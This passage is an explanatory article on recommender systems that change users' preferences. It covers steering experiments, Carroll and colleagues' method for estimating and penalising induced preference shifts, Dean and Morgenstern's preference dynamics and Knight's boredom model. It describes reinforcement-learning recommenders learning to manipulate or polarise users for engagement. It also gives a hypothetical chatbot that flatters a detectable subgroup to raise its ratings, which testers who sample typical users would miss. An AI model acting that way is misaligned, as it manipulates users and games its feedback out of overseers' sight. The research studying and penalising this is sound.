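The cause is less clear than the effect. The program hid the other button's rewards, which made that button seem less rewarding, so even participants who did not care about patterns had a reason to avoid it. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues did not test a version that hid those rewards but rewarded the target irregularly. They also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people liked the pattern itself, the ability to predict rewards or a feeling of control.

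### From two buttons to a platform

These results probably overstate how easily a shop could steer its customers. The two buttons were interchangeable, and the program controlled everything participants could learn about them. Someone choosing a film already has opinions about films, can read reviews and can turn the television off. Attempts to influence people outside the laboratory have been much less successful. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges (small changes in how options are presented) that estimated the average effect at only d = 0.04 after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results.

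However, a platform may have years of records for each person instead of 100 choices, and can change much more than the timing of rewards. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also chose many of their program's settings arbitrarily, so a better version might steer people more strongly. The experiments show that a program can steer people who know only what the program lets them find out. A shopper comparing unknown sellers on a single site is in a similar position, unlike one buying a familiar brand of coffee.

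### Why planning ahead can favour changing people

In the button task, participants wanted rewards throughout. A recommender that plans ahead may also gain by changing what people want. Suppose a viewer watches 50% of the documentaries a site recommends. If the site recommends quiz shows instead, the viewer watches only 30% of them for the first five visits, but then acquires a taste for them and watches 80%. With one recommendation per visit and a reward of 1 for each one watched, the long-term values are:

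- Documentaries: 0.5 / (1 − γ)
- Quiz shows: (0.3 + 0.5γ⁵) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, documentaries are worth 5.0 and quiz shows 5.95. A short-sighted system would never start recommending quiz shows, but one with γ above 0.83 would. It only has to learn that recommending quiz shows now leads to more viewing later, which requires no concept of changing the viewer's taste.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues give two reasons why some preferences are more profitable for a platform than others. The platform may have more content that suits those preferences, and people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones.

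SlateQ's policy could also increase its reward by shifting its simulated readers' interests towards topics with better documents, which was probably good for the readers. But the reward measured only engagement, so moving readers towards worse documents would have increased it too if those documents had kept them reading for longer.

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes a simulation of political content recommendation by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In the simulation, seeing opposing views made users more extreme, an effect that an earlier study had found on social media. A simple Q-learning recommender learned to change users' preferences, although nobody had programmed it to. If people with extreme views click more reliably on posts from their own side, a post that annoys users and makes them more extreme can lead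 to more clicks later. The result depends on the assumed reaction to opposing views, because the recommender would have a different incentive if seeing them made users more moderate.

A chatbot that learns from its users' ratings could have a similar incentive to treat some people differently. Suppose 95 out of 100 users give honest advice 4 stars and flattery 3, while the other five give honest advice 3 stars and flattery 5. If the chatbot has to treat everyone the same, honest advice gets the higher average rating, 3.95 stars against 3.10. But if it can recognise the five from their messages, it can raise the average to 4.05 by flattering only them. A company that tested the chatbot on typical users would see only honest advice.

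### Predicting a shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues propose that designers estimate how a recommender would change its users before releasing it. They represent a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u(t), and an item's features as another list, x. The item's value to the person, written u(t)·x, is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

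Nobody can observe u(t), the user's preferences at time t, so a neural network estimates the user's next preferences from the slates they have seen and the choices they have made. A conditional logit turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match what people chose. To test a new recommender, the method lets it pick a slate, simulates the user's choice, adds both to the history and repeats. This forecasts how the user's preferences would change under that recommender.

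They then compare the forecast with a baseline, a path of preferences that the designer considers safe. The difference at each step is

u(t)·x − u_safe(t)·x,

where x is the item the user picks under the new recommender. In other words, it measures how much less the item would be worth to the person the user would have been on the safe path. If preferences and items are directions on a compass and the user's taste has turned by 60°, an item that suits the new taste perfectly is worth 1 to the user now but only cos 60° = 0.5 by the old taste.

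Carroll and colleagues use two baselines: the user's initial preferences, and how those preferences would develop under random recommendations, which they call natural preference shifts. The penalised system is trained to maximise the equally weighted sum of an item's values under the user's current, initial and natural preferences.

The method was tested on simulated users whose preferences gradually shifted to suit the recommendations they expected to see. The table shows the total value of the items these users chose, measured by each standard.

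| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 9.7 |
| Plans ahead | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 6.3 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Plans ahead, penalised | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 16.1 |

Planning ahead increased engagement by 31%, but users ended up choosing items that had no value under their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender also changed users' preferences, though less, so banning long-term planning would not prevent preference shifts. With the penalty, the system that planned ahead stayed much closer to both baselines. The penalty reduced that system's engagement by 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but that a company would be unlikely to overlook.

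The penalised system had learned to maximise this sum, so its high score is not evidence that it was better for users. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a system could increase its reward by changing users' preferences. Users chose less randomly when their preferences were near one of two points, so the system could more easily give them what they wanted there. The experiment shows that the penalty works when a system has an incentive to change users' preferences, but not how often systems have that incentive in practice.

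When Carroll and colleagues trained and evaluated the systems using only the learned user model, the penalised system still scored higher. But the model overestimated the sum for the system without the penalty, giving 7.2 when the true figure was 3.4. For the penalised system, it gave 15.2 when the true figure was 15.5. The estimate was therefore least accurate for the recommender that changed people most, which is the one a company would most need to identify. A likely reason is that this recommender took users into situations that were rare in the training data.

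The method also depends on the assumed choice model. When that model was somewhat wrong, the network estimated preferences almost as well as before, and its predictions of choices became less accurate, which a company could notice. But a choice model can predict choices well and still count what people can't resist as what they want. The method would then protect people's weaknesses as if they were preferences.

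### Who chooses the baseline?

Neither of the two baselines above is neutral. Using people's initial preferences as the baseline penalises every change, including changes they would have made anyway. Carroll and colleagues consider this baseline very crude, and warn that a system that optimised for it alone would act to keep people the same.

Random recommendations depend on what the platform stocks, so they are less neutral than they seem. If 70% of a site's videos are celebrity gossip, a random recommender shows mostly gossip, and any taste for gossip that users develop counts as natural. The company therefore partly decides its users' natural preferences when it chooses which videos to buy. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the preferences of somebody who could consider all the content directly, but nobody can collect data on such a person, so they use random recommendations instead.

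In their method the designer chooses the baselines and the weight on each, so users have no say. One alternative is to ask people which tastes they would like to develop or lose. According to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, this information is necessary. Somebody who wants to learn to enjoy opera could then set a baseline that changes over time. But a system can influence these wishes too, so it would matter when the platform asked about them.

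### Keeping preferences where they are

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, examine what it would take to leave people's preferences unchanged. They treat a person's preferences p and each item q as directions, and measure how much the person likes the item by p·q, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the opposite. After each recommendation, the person's preferences become

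p + η(p·q)q,

rescaled to the original length. The number η sets how easily the person changes. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

If a site keeps recommending the same item, the tangent of the angle between the person and the item is divided by 1 + η each time. If the angle starts at 60° and η = 0.1, it falls to about 34° after ten recommendations.

| Recommendations so far | Angle | How much the person likes the item |
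|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60° | 0.50 |
| 10 | 34° | 0.83 |
| 20 | 14° | 0.97 |
| 30 | 6° | 0.995 |

The match has improved from mediocre to almost perfect, although the site has learned nothing more about the person. Compared with ideal recommendations from the start, the total loss is about 4.5 units, equivalent to four or five perfect recommendations, however long the person keeps using the site. Dean and Morgenstern prove that, in general, the total loss never exceeds a fixed limit with any item that a person likes even slightly. If user satisfaction is the only goal, a recommender in this model gains little by learning what people want.

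If the site gives each user the item closest to their tastes, people who started with somewhat different tastes end up with the same tastes. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. It differs from polarisation, in which a whole population moves to two opposite poles, because a site with many items can have many clusters of users with the same tastes.

They therefore propose a different goal, stationary preferences, which rewards the system for keeping p close to where it started. Recommending the closest item every time does not achieve this, because if that item is 20° away, the person's taste gradually moves 20°. A random mixture can do better, because the items shift the person's taste in different directions. With two items, one 30° to the left of the person's taste and the other 30° to the right, showing each half the time leaves the person's taste roughly where it started. However,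 the person likes each item at only cos 30° = 0.87, while their liking for the fixed item would eventually reach almost 1.

The mixture fails if the two items are more than 45° from the person's taste on either side, because it then pulls the person away from that taste. The proof also assumes that people become less easily influenced over time, since otherwise each new item would keep shifting their preferences. And the system needs the person's initial preferences, which it can estimate only by making recommendations that change them. Dean and Morgenstern prove that it can still recover the initial preferences if the recommendations are varied enough and the person's reactions contain no noise.

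All of this follows from an assumed rule for how people's preferences change. Under that rule, people never tire of an item they like, and Dean and Morgenstern note that boredom would have the opposite effect.

### Influence that people welcome

Every recommender affects taste, and so do teachers, friends and radio stations. Many people are glad that someone made them listen to jazz until they liked it. A rule that people's preferences should not change would forbid this.

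Samsun Knight formalises this objection in an economic model, described in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored* (Salvador, 2026). Knight assumes that people enjoy a style of music more as they become familiar with it, then less once they have heard too much of it. Under this assumption, a system that maximises immediate engagement can drop an unfamiliar style before the listener has had time to like it, and can keep playing a favourite after the listener has begun to tire of it.

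For example, suppose the next six plays of a listener's favourite style would be worth 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3, while six plays of a new style would be worth 2, 5, 8, 8, 7 and 6. A short-sighted system considers only the next play. The first play of the new style is worth less than any play of the favourite, so the system plays the favourite all six times, for a total of 33. Two plays of the favourite and four of the new style would be worth 38. The system serves the listener badly even though it predicts the value of each next play perfectly. As with the video site that showed only light clips, the mistake won't show up in its records.

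In Knight's simulations, moderate prediction error sometimes made listeners better off by giving them variety, but too much made them worse off. A platform could also add variety on purpose, so the model supports exploration and longer-term goals rather than bad predictions.

This result complicates the case against planning ahead. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the system that planned ahead changed people most, and the penalty made it safer. In the six-play example, a system has to plan ahead to find the better sequence, and a penalty based on the listener's initial preferences would make it less likely to choose that sequence. The quiz-show viewer and the music listener both start with something they don't much like and end up enjoying it. We can't tell which influence was welcome from the size of the change or the later enjoyment. It might help to know whether the person would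 have agreed to it beforehand, whether they can easily go back, and whether the platform would have recommended the same thing if it had nothing to gain.

It is also unclear whether human curators would do better than recommender systems. Salvador reports a prediction from Knight's model that systems built for short-term engagement will bore people faster than human curators, who may stick with an unproven work. But in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight uses the example of hip-hop, which began at Bronx block parties in the 1970s and which human gatekeepers in the mainstream ignored for years. The model has not yet been tested against real listeners, and it doesn't estimate how many people are bored.

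### Looking for shifts in real users

There is much less evidence about real platforms. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice. They cite experiments in which recommendations or search results affected people's preferences, but such experiments do not show how a recommender affects its users over months or years.

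Live tests show that recommenders can change what people consume. Salvador reports that when Spotify tested a new podcast recommender with millions of users, listening outside people's usual habits rose by up to 5.4% and discovery of new shows by up to 14.3%. These figures come from the company and do not show whether anyone's taste changed. A listener may try a new show because it is at the top of the screen, then go back to the old ones once it disappears.

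The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues came closer to measuring a change in the person, because participants reported what they thought of their political opponents after each tweet. But they answered immediately, so the lower opinions that followed tweets chosen by the algorithm may have recovered within the hour.

A platform could separate a preference shift from a steered choice by giving two randomly chosen groups different recommenders for several months, then showing both the same varied selection and comparing what they pick. If the groups still choose differently after some time with identical recommendations, their tastes or habits have probably changed. The three-week YouTube test of SlateQ compared engagement while the groups were still seeing different recommendations, so its results could not separate a lasting change in taste from the effect of a better list.
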